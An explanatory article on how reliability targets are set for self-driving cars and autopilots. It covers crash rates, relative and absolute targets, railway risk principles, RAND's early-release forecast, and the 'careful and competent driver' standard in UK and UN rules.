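# Reliability targets for self-driving cars, autopilots and other task-specific AI

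## What a reliability target is

A reliability target is a stated limit on how often an AI system may cause harm of a given severity in one defined task, such as driving in a city or landing an aircraft. Aircraft makers have worked to such limits for decades, and governments are now writing looser versions for self-driving cars. These limits are appealing because people can check whether a system meets them without deciding whether they would trust it with anything else.

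Suppose a city council receives two proposals. The first would let a company run driverless taxis for as long as they crash less often than human drivers do on the same streets. The second would have an AI system take over the city's transport policy, setting bus fares and speed limits, closing streets to cars and spending the budget for new tram lines. The second system would hold general authority, which is the power to decide across many areas, or to set aims, with no fixed task limiting it. The council could hold the taxis to a reliability target, but it is hard to see what target it could write for the second system.

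One reason is that the taxi's task is limited. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines driving as moment-to-moment steering, braking, watching and manoeuvring, and excludes "strategic functions such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". So the passenger picks the destination and the car gets there. Transport policy consists largely of strategic decisions like these for a whole city, such as who should be able to get where, and at whose expense.

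Harm from driving is also countable. A crash happens at a particular time and place, and it leaves damage that police, insurers and hospitals can record. Some effects of a transport policy, such as road deaths and late buses, are countable too, but most of the policy-maker's job is deciding how to weigh these against one another and against things like noise or the survival of a shopping street. If the council fixed the weights and a list of permitted measures in advance, it could perhaps write a target, but it would no longer be giving the policy-maker the general authority it had proposed.

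The taxi is also easier to compare with an alternative than a transport policy is. Thousands of people drive the same streets every day, so the council can compare the taxi's crash rate with theirs. A city has only one transport policy at a time, so the council would have to compare it with earlier policies or with other cities. But fuel prices and the population have changed since the earlier policies, other cities differ in many ways, and a tram line may take twenty years to show its effect.

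The council can also take some or all of the taxis off the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict an operator's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the department barred driverless cars run by Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest robotaxi service in the United States, from all California freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on one freeway, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were creating a break in traffic on a second. The cars kept operating on surface streets, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California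 DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo says that the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, so the department acted before anyone was hurt. Regulators can also withdraw permits. Cruise, once a rival robotaxi company, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

A council could formally dismiss an AI policy-maker just as quickly, but the tram tracks and signed contracts would remain, and after some years the officials who used to do the work might have left. It is harder to say whether anyone can write reliability targets for general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots, which fall somewhere between the two proposals.

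### Who is driving, and where

A crash rate describes a driver, so a reliability target must specify who or what is driving. The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It defines six levels of driving automation by the roles of the person and the machine.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
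|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does the whole driving task under stated conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
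| 4 | High driving automation | Does the whole task under stated conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Need not take over |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever a person could drive | Need not take over |

For reliability targets, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Below Level 3, the technology is driver assistance, and a person must watch the road and remains the driver. (SAE uses the term "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but people commonly apply it to Level 2 as well.) From Level 3 up, SAE uses the term "automated driving system" for technology that does the whole driving task under stated conditions without a person supervising it. Adaptive cruise control remains driver assistance even when the driver neglects to watch the road, and that person is still the driver. The level applies to whichever feature is engaged, and one car may offer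 features at several levels.

A low crash rate with driver assistance reflects the driver and the machine together, so it gives little idea of how the machine would do alone. An automated driving system has its own record, though people may still help it remotely. For example, the European Commission allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is standing still, but does not allow the operator to drive.

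Makers also design an automated driving system for particular roads, speeds, weather and times. Engineers call these conditions its "operational design domain". For Waymo in Northern California, they include a boundary on a map, which is on file with the California Public Utilities Commission and which the DMV agreed to widen in November 2025. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can also close off an area electronically, and operators then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it.

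A crash rate measured in one set of conditions does not carry over to another. A car's excellent record on dry streets in Phoenix does not show how safely it drives on snow. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it is not direct evidence about freeways, which California has now closed to the company's driverless cars. The British government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, includes a principle that self-driving vehicles should drive themselves only within the limits of their design and have a strategy ready for when they risk going beyond those limits.

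### Exposure, rate and severity

Crash counts can mislead when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while crashes per million miles fell. Nationally, the US road safety regulator recorded about 120 crashes a month involving automated driving systems in the first four months of 2026, up from 85 a month the year before, according to the Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. Without the mileage, those counts don't show whether the cars got better or worse.

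The rate of harmful events is the number of events divided by the exposure, meaning the miles, hours or flights over which they could have occurred.

rate = number of harmful events ÷ exposure

A fleet with 60 injury crashes in 100 million miles has a rate of 0.6 per million miles. A second fleet with 20 injury crashes in 10 million miles has a rate of 2 per million, so it is more than three times as dangerous per mile despite having had fewer injury crashes.

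The unit of exposure can change how two systems compare. Two cars might each have one injury crash per million miles, one averaging 15 miles an hour in town and the other 60 on a freeway. They are equally safe per mile, but the freeway car has four times as many injury crashes per hour because it covers a million miles in a quarter of the time. Neither unit is much use for an automatic landing system, because the danger comes once per flight, however long the flight is.

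The word "crash" also covers events of very different severity. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of the collisions it had reported changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than one mile an hour, which usually means dents and scratches. A target that counted these together with fatal crashes would mostly measure minor collisions.

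Analysts therefore sort events by severity. The lowest class is property damage, followed by crashes in which somebody reports an injury, however slight. Waymo's top class, "serious injury or worse", covers crashes in which the police record an incapacitating injury or a death. Airbag deployment is another marker of a hard impact, and it does not depend on anyone's judgement of how badly a person is hurt. Each class has its own rate, and a system may do well in one and poorly in another, so a target has to specify the severity it limits.

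### Relative and absolute targets

A relative target limits a system's rate of harm by comparison with people doing the same task. Let *r* be the system's rate and *h* the human rate, for harm of the same severity under the same conditions. The target is then *r* ≤ *k* × *h*. With *k* = 1, the system must do at least as well as people, and with *k* = 0.5, it may cause harm at most half as often. An absolute target is a fixed limit, *r* ≤ *c*, that does not depend on the human rate.

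Road regulators have mostly chosen relative targets. The British government proposes that a self-driving vehicle should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which it regards as a higher standard than the average driver. New UN rules similarly require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Waymo also compares itself with people, and reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark. Aviation provides the standard example of an absolute target, which doesn't depend on how well human pilots fly. Regulators require any system failure that would probably destroy a large airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

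A relative target changes with the performance of the people it refers to. Britain aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on its roads by 65 percent by 2035, against a 2022 to 2024 baseline. If it succeeded, a target tied to the average driver's record would become much stricter without any change to the rules.

A target can combine the two kinds. In a footnote to its 2022 rules, the European Commission suggests that regulators could consider 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, when they first admit automated vehicles to the market. This figure is absolute, but the Commission took it from current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle adds no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. At an average of 30 miles an hour, ten million hours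 is 300 million miles, slightly more than all of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026.

A relative standard need not contain a number. Some people suggested that the British government require self-driving vehicles to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined, partly because early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results and partly because collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. It plans instead to judge whether the vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, for instance in anticipating hazards. This standard is looser than a reliability target in the strict sense, which limits how often harm occurs and so needs a rate. The government will still have to monitor how the vehicles perform once they are in use.

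### Why the accepted rate is above zero

Engineers use "safe" in a weaker sense than everyday speech, where it means free from danger. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that technical standards treat safety as freedom from unreasonable risk, and risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. By this definition, a system that can hurt people is still safe if its risk stays below a level that society has agreed to tolerate, usually because it expects some benefit in return.

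Zero crashes is out of reach, partly because the developers of a self-driving car cannot foresee every situation on an open road. They could make the car more cautious, but it would then be less useful for getting around, and at the extreme it would stay parked. Another driver can hit the car from behind while it is stopped at a red light, and Waymo's published crash rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The British government also concludes that expecting zero collisions would be unrealistic, but for a different reason. It argues that automated vehicles will handle some parts of driving differently from people and may bring new risks into mixed traffic.

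Laws written as if zero risk were possible cause problems. Nolte and colleagues found that some provisions in Germany's rules for autonomous vehicles forbid the vehicles from endangering life and limb. They argue that this wording, taken literally, prohibits automated vehicles from operating at all. Other passages in the same rules accept the ordinary level of risk in local traffic, so a manufacturer has to guess which passage a court would follow.

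Meeting an accepted crash rate is a condition for letting a fleet operate, but it does not excuse individual crashes. Even if the fleet has an excellent record overall, investigators can ask whether a car should have braked sooner. Under California's new rules, police can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation.

### Self-driving services and aircraft automation in late 2026

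Robotaxis have become an ordinary commercial service in parts of the United States. Waymo had around 4,000 of them in May 2026. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that by November the company was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. By then it had also paused freeway rides in every market that had them, although California's freeway ban applies only in that state. Its coverage of ordinary streets is still growing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week.

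Its American rivals are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox is expanding from a small base, and Tesla has launched its Cybercab in Austin, but federal regulators opened an investigation into the vehicle one day later. Abroad, the main operators are Chinese. Jacobs's *The global robotaxi rollout is accelerating faster than expected* describes commercial services by Baidu and Pony.ai in several Chinese cities and driverless rides by WeRide in Abu Dhabi. Britain has no self-driving vehicles in use at scale.

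A UN vehicle standards forum approved the UN rules in June 2026, but they are not yet in force. Countries that belong to the underlying agreement have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

Aircraft automation is older and more settled than self-driving cars. Autopilots fly most of a typical airline journey, and many airliners can land themselves in fog at airports with the right equipment. Two pilots still sit in the cockpit, and either can switch the autopilot off.

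## The argument that doing better than people is enough

Many supporters of self-driving cars think the cars should be allowed on the road once they crash less often than human drivers do.

1. Society accepts the harm that people now cause in the task.
2. The system replaces people in that same task.
3. It causes less harm than they do.
4. Its future performance will resemble its record.
5. Therefore its makers may deploy it.

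Some people go further and conclude that the makers *should* deploy the system, because every year of delay leaves the driving to people, who crash more. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Goodall considers a version of this argument, in which whoever slows the technology indirectly harms the people who die while waiting for it. He calls it perhaps the strongest argument against research into the ethics of automated vehicles. He replies that the cars need public trust, which they will only get if they behave acceptably, and that society might reject the cars even if total deaths fell, if more cyclists died.

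Judging whether a system causes less harm than people do, and will continue to, requires crash data and enough miles of driving to measure events as rare as deaths. The premises about acceptance and replacement get less attention, and both are weaker than they look.

### A "positive balance of risks"

The best-known official version of the argument comes from an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister. It first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. Under the second, licensing an automated system is unjustifiable unless it "promises to produce at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this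 a positive balance of risks, and engineers now usually say "positive risk balance", meaning less total harm with the system than human drivers would cause in the same conditions.

The authorities may not license a system that lacks a positive balance, but it doesn't follow that they may license every system that has one. The commission's third rule comes closer to permitting that, since under it technically unavoidable risks are no bar to automated driving if the balance is fundamentally positive. But the commission did not say that doing better than human drivers is enough. Under its other rules, the technology should prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and nobody may offset one victim against another. The commission also thought that introducing automated driving might be ethically required where it would limit harm, but that greater safety alone could not justify forcing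 people to use it.

To use the rule, engineers need the rate of harm from human driving in the conditions where the system will drive. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example for a system that drives in traffic jams. It assumes that a billion hours of manual driving cause 10 deaths, 140 severe injuries and 750 slight ones, and it requires the system to reduce that risk on average. Ten deaths in a billion hours is a tenth of the 10⁻⁷ per hour that the European Commission suggests for automated vehicles generally. The example's figures are illustrative, but they show how much the standard can vary with the operating conditions. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's rules make the acceptable risk depend on those conditions, while UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, does not.

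### Whether society ever accepted road deaths

Koopman (2023), an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, reports in the talk *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* that 36,096 people died on American roads in 2019. Americans put up with these deaths, but that does not mean they consider them acceptable.

Sweden has officially rejected the idea of an acceptable road toll. Its road authorities introduced a policy called Vision Zero in 1995, and parliament endorsed it two years later, according to *Safe Traffic*, a Swedish Road Administration brochure. *Vision Zero* (1999), by Tingvall and Haworth, gives the policy's ethical rules, including that "life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". The designers of the road system are ultimately responsible for safety. If road users break the rules or make mistakes and get hurt, the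 designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. In *How dreams can become reality*, a history of the policy by Sweden's transport agency, Trafikverket, Tingvall recalls wondering what an "acceptable" level of lost life in traffic could be.

A supporter of Vision Zero can still prefer 20,000 deaths to 36,000 and welcome safer cars, but can't accept that a robotaxi company is free to cause deaths as long as it causes fewer than human drivers do. After each death, the company would have to look for a way to prevent the next one, even if its fleet's death rate were far below that of human drivers.

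Countries without such a policy do not simply accept road deaths either. On Koopman's figures, 28 percent of fatal American crashes involve a driver impaired by alcohol, and 26 percent involve speeding. Police and courts punish both. On the other hand, legislators could have required a breath-test lock in every car and have not done so, which suggests at least a grudging tolerance. (Whether drunk drivers belong in the comparison at all is part of the question of which human driver should set the standard.)

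People also tolerate more risk when they choose it. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, draw on earlier research into the yearly risks of death that people accept. People accept up to about one in 100 for activities they choose freely, such as dangerous sports, but only about one in 100,000 for risks at work. They accept about one in a million for risks they don't choose, such as a train crash, and one in ten million for large technologies like nuclear power.

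This seems to favour a stricter limit for robotaxis, since pedestrians haven't chosen to share the street with them, though they haven't chosen to share it with human drivers either. About 11 in every 100,000 Americans died on the roads in 2019, more than a hundred times the one in a million that people supposedly accept for risks they don't choose. People appear to tolerate more risk from driving, perhaps because most adults drive and benefit from it. The argument assumes that this tolerance extends to a company's machines, and someone could understand the statistics and still reject that assumption.

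### Whether the system replaces people in the same task

In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?*, Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at the car-parts maker Bosch, questions the comparison with human drivers, noting that one could regard automated driving as a fundamentally new technology rather than a replacement for the human driver. It also has its own ways of failing, such as the systematic software faults and cyberattacks that Junietz and colleagues mention. Unlike a human driver's mistake, either could affect a whole fleet at once.

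Even if the task is the same, the human rate changes over time, and in America it has sometimes worsened. RAND (2018), an American research institute, told legislators about a year in which road deaths rose to 35,000, the largest percentage increase in more than half a century. Americans had driven more and less safely, and phones and other distractions had offset the gains from better safety equipment. The National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024) reports that almost 43,000 people died in each of 2021 and 2022, about 10,000 more than in 2011. A relative target becomes easier to meet when people drive worse, and it is hard to see why a robotaxi company should be allowed to cause more deaths because people text while driving.

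When human driving improves, as Britain plans, a target based on it becomes stricter. Junietz and colleagues allow for this by comparing automated vehicles with the trend in recent deaths on German motorways, extended into the future. At first they would let the total exceed the trend by one standard deviation, or about 23 fatal accidents a year. Once automated vehicles did all the driving, the death rate would have to be three standard deviations below the trend. They admit that nobody can observe how many people would have died without the technology.

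The system may also drive more than the people it replaces. A taxi with no driver to pay can be cheap enough to attract new trips, including trips that people used to make by train. It drives some miles empty on its way to the next passenger.

Suppose a city's residents drive 100 million miles a year, with two injury crashes per million miles, on trips that robotaxis then take over.

human drivers: 100 million miles × 2 per million = 200 crashes

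The robotaxis' crash rate is 20 percent lower, at 1.6 per million miles. If they drove only the miles they replaced, they would have 160 crashes. But because rides are cheap, they drive 130 million miles.

robotaxis: 130 million miles × 1.6 per million = 208 crashes

Each mile is safer, but the city has eight more crashes than before. If some of the new passengers came from buses or trains, the city should subtract the injuries they would have suffered there, though these would usually be few. If the system's crash rate is lower by a fraction *s*, the gain disappears once the miles have grown by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). A system that is 10 percent safer loses its advantage with 11 percent more miles. With the 82 percent reduction that Waymo reports for injury crashes, the fleet would have to drive more than five times the miles it replaced before the gain disappeared. Extra travel is therefore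 a serious objection to a system that is slightly better than people, but the objection weakens as the system gets safer.

Whether the extra trips justify the extra crashes depends on who takes the trips. Some passengers may be blind or too frail to drive, and the German commission counted their mobility among the benefits of automated driving. A council could reasonably accept eight crashes in exchange for that mobility. But it would then be defending the robotaxis as useful, and could no longer claim that they had made the city safer.

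### Older principles for accepting risk

Long before self-driving cars, engineers had to decide how much risk was tolerable. Railway engineers in Europe use three principles, which CENELEC's draft standard *Railway Applications* (2015) sets out as guidance in an annex.

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall". It requires a new system to carry no more risk than an equivalent existing one. This relative target is the closest precedent for the argument from human performance. Because the comparison is of overall risk, an engineer can make up for a new danger in one place with a larger improvement elsewhere.

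Minimum endogenous mortality gives an absolute target. Death rates vary with age and are lowest at about ten years old. In the German figures that Junietz and colleagues use, about one child in 20,000 dies at that age each year. Under this principle, a single technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate to anyone's risk, because people live with several such systems at once. The limit is therefore at most one death a year for every 400,000 people exposed.

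ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable" and is central to British workplace safety law. It goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"*. An employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The test deliberately favours safety, so a precaution can be compulsory even if it fails a standard cost-benefit analysis.

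The three can give different answers for the same car. Burton imagines an automated driving system that is unusually likely to misidentify construction workers on a motorway and hit them. These crashes would hardly affect the average, because most miles are driven with no workers present. Suppose human drivers cause 400 deaths a year on a country's motorways, including two among its 80,000 motorway construction workers. The automated system would cause 250 deaths, including four of these workers. For £3 million, its maker could train it to recognise them better and cut their deaths from four to one.

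| Principle | Before the £3 million fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | Accepts: 250 deaths against 400 | Accepts |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Rejects: one worker in 20,000 dies each year, 20 times the limit | Rejects: one in 80,000, still 5 times the limit |
| ALARP | Rejects: the fix is cheap for three lives a year | Accepts, if any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate |

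Human drivers would also fail the mortality limit, since they kill one worker in 40,000 each year. Applied strictly, the limit would keep out a system that halved the workers' risk, so it is a poor guide for roads that are already dangerous. GAMAB is too lenient, because it would let the maker save £3 million and leave three workers to die every year. ALARP gives the most sensible answer here, but it works only if someone knows about the fix and a regulator can judge its cost. Under ALARP, beating human drivers may not be enough. If ordinary good engineering would make a car far safer than the average driver, a maker who stops at the average has left out a reasonable precaution.

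### The RAND forecast of lives saved by early release

The principles above compare risks at one moment. The argument that makers should deploy early is about what happens over decades, and it has relied mainly on a forecast. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model of road deaths with and without automated vehicles. The user enters assumptions about how quickly people adopt the vehicles, how safe they are at first and later, how much extra travel they cause and how the safety of ordinary cars changes, and the model calculates the deaths each year. Kalra and Groves stress that it doesn't predict whether the assumptions will come true.

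RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compares allowing automated vehicles on sale when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long term, waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in any scenario tested, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over the shorter term, early release saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios.

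| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when sales begin | 10 percent safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Share of US miles reaches 80 percent | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves 520,000 more lives than later release, partly because it begins twenty years sooner, but the result also depends on the cars improving rapidly. Kalra and Groves reasoned that cars improve by driving on more roads and in more situations, so large numbers in daily use would improve faster than a few test vehicles. In the early scenario, the cars are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. The two policies could save similar numbers of lives if cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, but they thought this implausible.

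Aviation offers some support for letting a system become safer while in use. Junietz and colleagues cite Airbus data in which each new generation of airliner began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the existing fleet, but had the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. A strict rule of positive risk balance from the first day might have kept those aircraft out of service.

Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, called the forecast "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress (2017), noting the lack of agreement on how to compare automated vehicles with people. Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

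Nine years later, neither scenario has happened. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and robotaxi companies kept their vehicles and sold rides instead. Koopman's figures imply that Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 are less than 0.01 percent of that. Yet the company's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes suggests that its cars became much safer than human drivers without being widely deployed.

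This weakens the forecast's case for releasing cars that are barely better than people, but doesn't refute it. Waymo's figure covers injuries, not deaths, on surface streets in selected cities, while RAND compared cars with the average driver on all American roads. Waymo also needed public roads to learn on. Still, the harm from demanding a wide safety margin looks smaller now than it did in 2017, at least for fleets that stay within limited areas. Slow expansion after a system has become much safer than people still leads to avoidable deaths.

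A public backlash could reverse the result. Kalra warned that anger over one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. She concluded that the right moment for release probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. The model has no separate input for a backlash, though a user can enter it as slower adoption. For example, if a crash in 2021 had led to a ban until 2040, early release would have lost nearly all of its twenty-year head start, and distrustful buyers might then have adopted the cars more slowly than in the waiting scenario.

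The backlash since 2017 has been milder than Kalra feared. Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, list an incident involving Cruise among those that stirred debate about safety. Cruise lost its California permits but Waymo kept expanding, so a backlash against one company evidently need not stop the others. The outcome might be different if the leading company caused the crash. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, observes that people still treat a death caused by a computer differently from one caused by a human driver, though he expects this to change with experience.

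### How much better a system should be

The least demanding standards require little or no improvement on human drivers. GAMAB requires none, and RAND's early-release policy requires only 10 percent. Koopman argues that self-driving cars should be 100 times safer. According to notes from his 2023 talk, he multiplies two factors of ten, one for uncertainty about how the cars will perform and one for the way they redistribute risk among road users.

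The number is less extreme than it sounds because it includes a margin for error, like the extra steel in a bridge. Suppose that human drivers cause one death in 100 million miles and that a team believes its car will cause one in 10 billion. If the team has overlooked some rare danger and the true rate is ten times higher, the car is still ten times safer than people. Even if the risk to some group, such as pedestrians at night, is ten times higher again, that group is no worse off than before. If a team aims for a car only 10 percent safer than people, a death rate just over 11 percent above its estimate would make the car more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

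No robotaxi company has shown anything like a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes makes its cars five to six times safer than its benchmark by that measure. But a margin for uncertainty should shrink as the driving record grows, so a company with hundreds of millions of miles needs a smaller margin than one about to start. Koopman's factor of 100 is most persuasive for a new system, whose safety is mainly an estimate.

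Koopman and RAND also disagree about whom the decision should protect. RAND added up lives over fifty years, so a few more deaths at the beginning could be worth it if there were many fewer later. Koopman objects that testing endangers other road users who never agreed to it, and that speeding up deployment doesn't justify raising their risk. His objection is strongest when a car might be worse than people at first. If the car is already better, releasing it early mostly protects bystanders too, and the dispute is about how sure anyone can be that it is better.

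One way to manage that uncertainty, which Junietz and colleagues discuss, is to limit the number of vehicles at first and watch how they perform. This also limits the harm if the estimate is wrong. A fleet that drove 100 million miles a year and turned out to be twice as dangerous as the average American driver would cause about one extra death a year. If the fleet did all of the country's driving, it would cause about 36,000 extra deaths a year.

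## Which human driver sets the standard

A relative target is set against a human rate of harm, which depends on which drivers the regulator counts. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is relative to the average for drivers in its cities, which includes people who were drunk, texting or half asleep. Waymo's cars would probably have a smaller advantage over sober, attentive drivers, though nobody knows how much smaller.

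### Five possible drivers

Regulators could choose among at least five human yardsticks, each of which needs different evidence.

| Yardstick | Whom it covers | What a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Everyone, including drunk and distracted people | Crashes, miles driven and a correction for unreported crashes |
| Unimpaired driver | Sober, alert and attentive people | The same, minus the crashes and miles of impaired drivers |
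| Driver with no at-fault crash | Anyone who has not caused a crash | A finding of fault for every crash |
| Careful and competent driver | Skilled people who are also attentive and sober | A model or description of how such a person drives |
| Safest few percent | The people with the lowest risk | A reliable measure of each person's risk |

The average crash rate of human drivers is the easiest standard to measure, but it does not represent a typical driver. If a minority of dangerous drivers cause a large share of the crashes, most people drive more safely than the average. A system could then match the average and still be less safe than most of the drivers it replaces.

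To estimate a sober driver's crash rate from the average driver's, an analyst has to remove both the crashes and the miles of drunk drivers. Police often test for alcohol after a serious crash, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. For fatal crashes, the missing mileage data matters less than one might expect. As an example, an analyst could use Koopman's figure that 28 percent of fatal crashes involve alcohol and assume that impaired drivers cover 1 percent of all miles.

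remaining crashes ÷ remaining miles = 0.72 ÷ 0.99 = 0.73 of the average rate

If they covered 5 percent of the miles, the result would be 0.76, so the target becomes about a quarter stricter either way. Distraction is harder to remove. People spend a good part of their driving time glancing at phones, passengers and dashboards, and the answer depends heavily on the estimate of how much. A crash report may not mention the phone, so researchers would have to film people as they drive to get that estimate.

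A standard based on a driver who causes no crashes would allow the system no at-fault crashes, but it wouldn't count crashes that someone else starts, even those an alert driver would have avoided. People with clean records are also common. Waymo's human benchmark for its cities is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would be in one about every 27 years, whoever was at fault, and more than two-thirds of average drivers would go ten years without one. A clean record therefore can't identify the safest 5 percent. A regulator would need a substitute, such as records of speeding and hard braking, and would have to show that it predicts crashes.

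No agency keeps crash statistics on careful and competent drivers either. Lawmakers have nevertheless settled on them.

### The careful and competent driver in law

Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three of these standards during a four-year review of automated vehicles. *Automated vehicles* recounts that they asked whether the vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In 2022 the Commissions recommended that the law require ministers to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed the competent and careful driver. In a further consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported this proposal and 39 percent opposed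 it.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim at two outcomes. Authorised vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers or safer (the Act says "equivalent to, or higher than"), and British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The second outcome is a separate requirement because safe individual vehicles might not make the roads safer, for instance if cheap rides added a lot of traffic. In its draft principles, published in June 2026, the government proposes "equivalent" for the first outcome, the lowest standard the Act permits.

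UN Regulation 185, the new regulation on automated driving systems, sets the same standard, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". It is due to take effect at the end of January 2027 unless too many countries object. In June 2026, the same UN forum adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, for a separate agreement whose members include the United States. The companion text applies in a country only after that country writes it into its own rules. The January 2026 draft required both the human-driver standard and freedom from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

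Draft UN guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they define and apply the standard of a competent and careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposed wording lets a manufacturer compare its system with a modelled driver, assess it against a list of behaviours, or do both, and no approach is presumed to be better. Two cars could therefore both pass after being compared with drivers of quite different ability, so a regulator has to judge the manufacturer's choice of driver as well as the car.

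### Reference driver models

A reference driver model is a formula for how an attentive human would react in a given conflict. Engineers simulate the conflict once with the modelled human driving and once with the automated system, then compare the results.

The driver models with the longest regulatory history are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the earlier rule for automated lane keeping on motorways. It requires the system to reduce risks to the level "at which a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks". An annex contains two models, one simpler than the other, and covers three kinds of conflict: another car cuts in ahead, the car in front swerves out of the lane to reveal a slower one, or the car in front brakes suddenly.

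1. The other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver can brake.
4. If the cars would then collide within two seconds, the driver brakes, reaching 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) after 0.6 seconds.

The modelled driver brakes but never steers. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels 19 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking can begin. If the driver still avoids the collision, the conflict counts as preventable and the system should avoid it too; otherwise it counts as unpreventable. According to the annex, a system may be able to prevent some of the collisions classed as unpreventable, but the model does not require it to.

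The annex's alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars. It brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and harder if a crash looks imminent.

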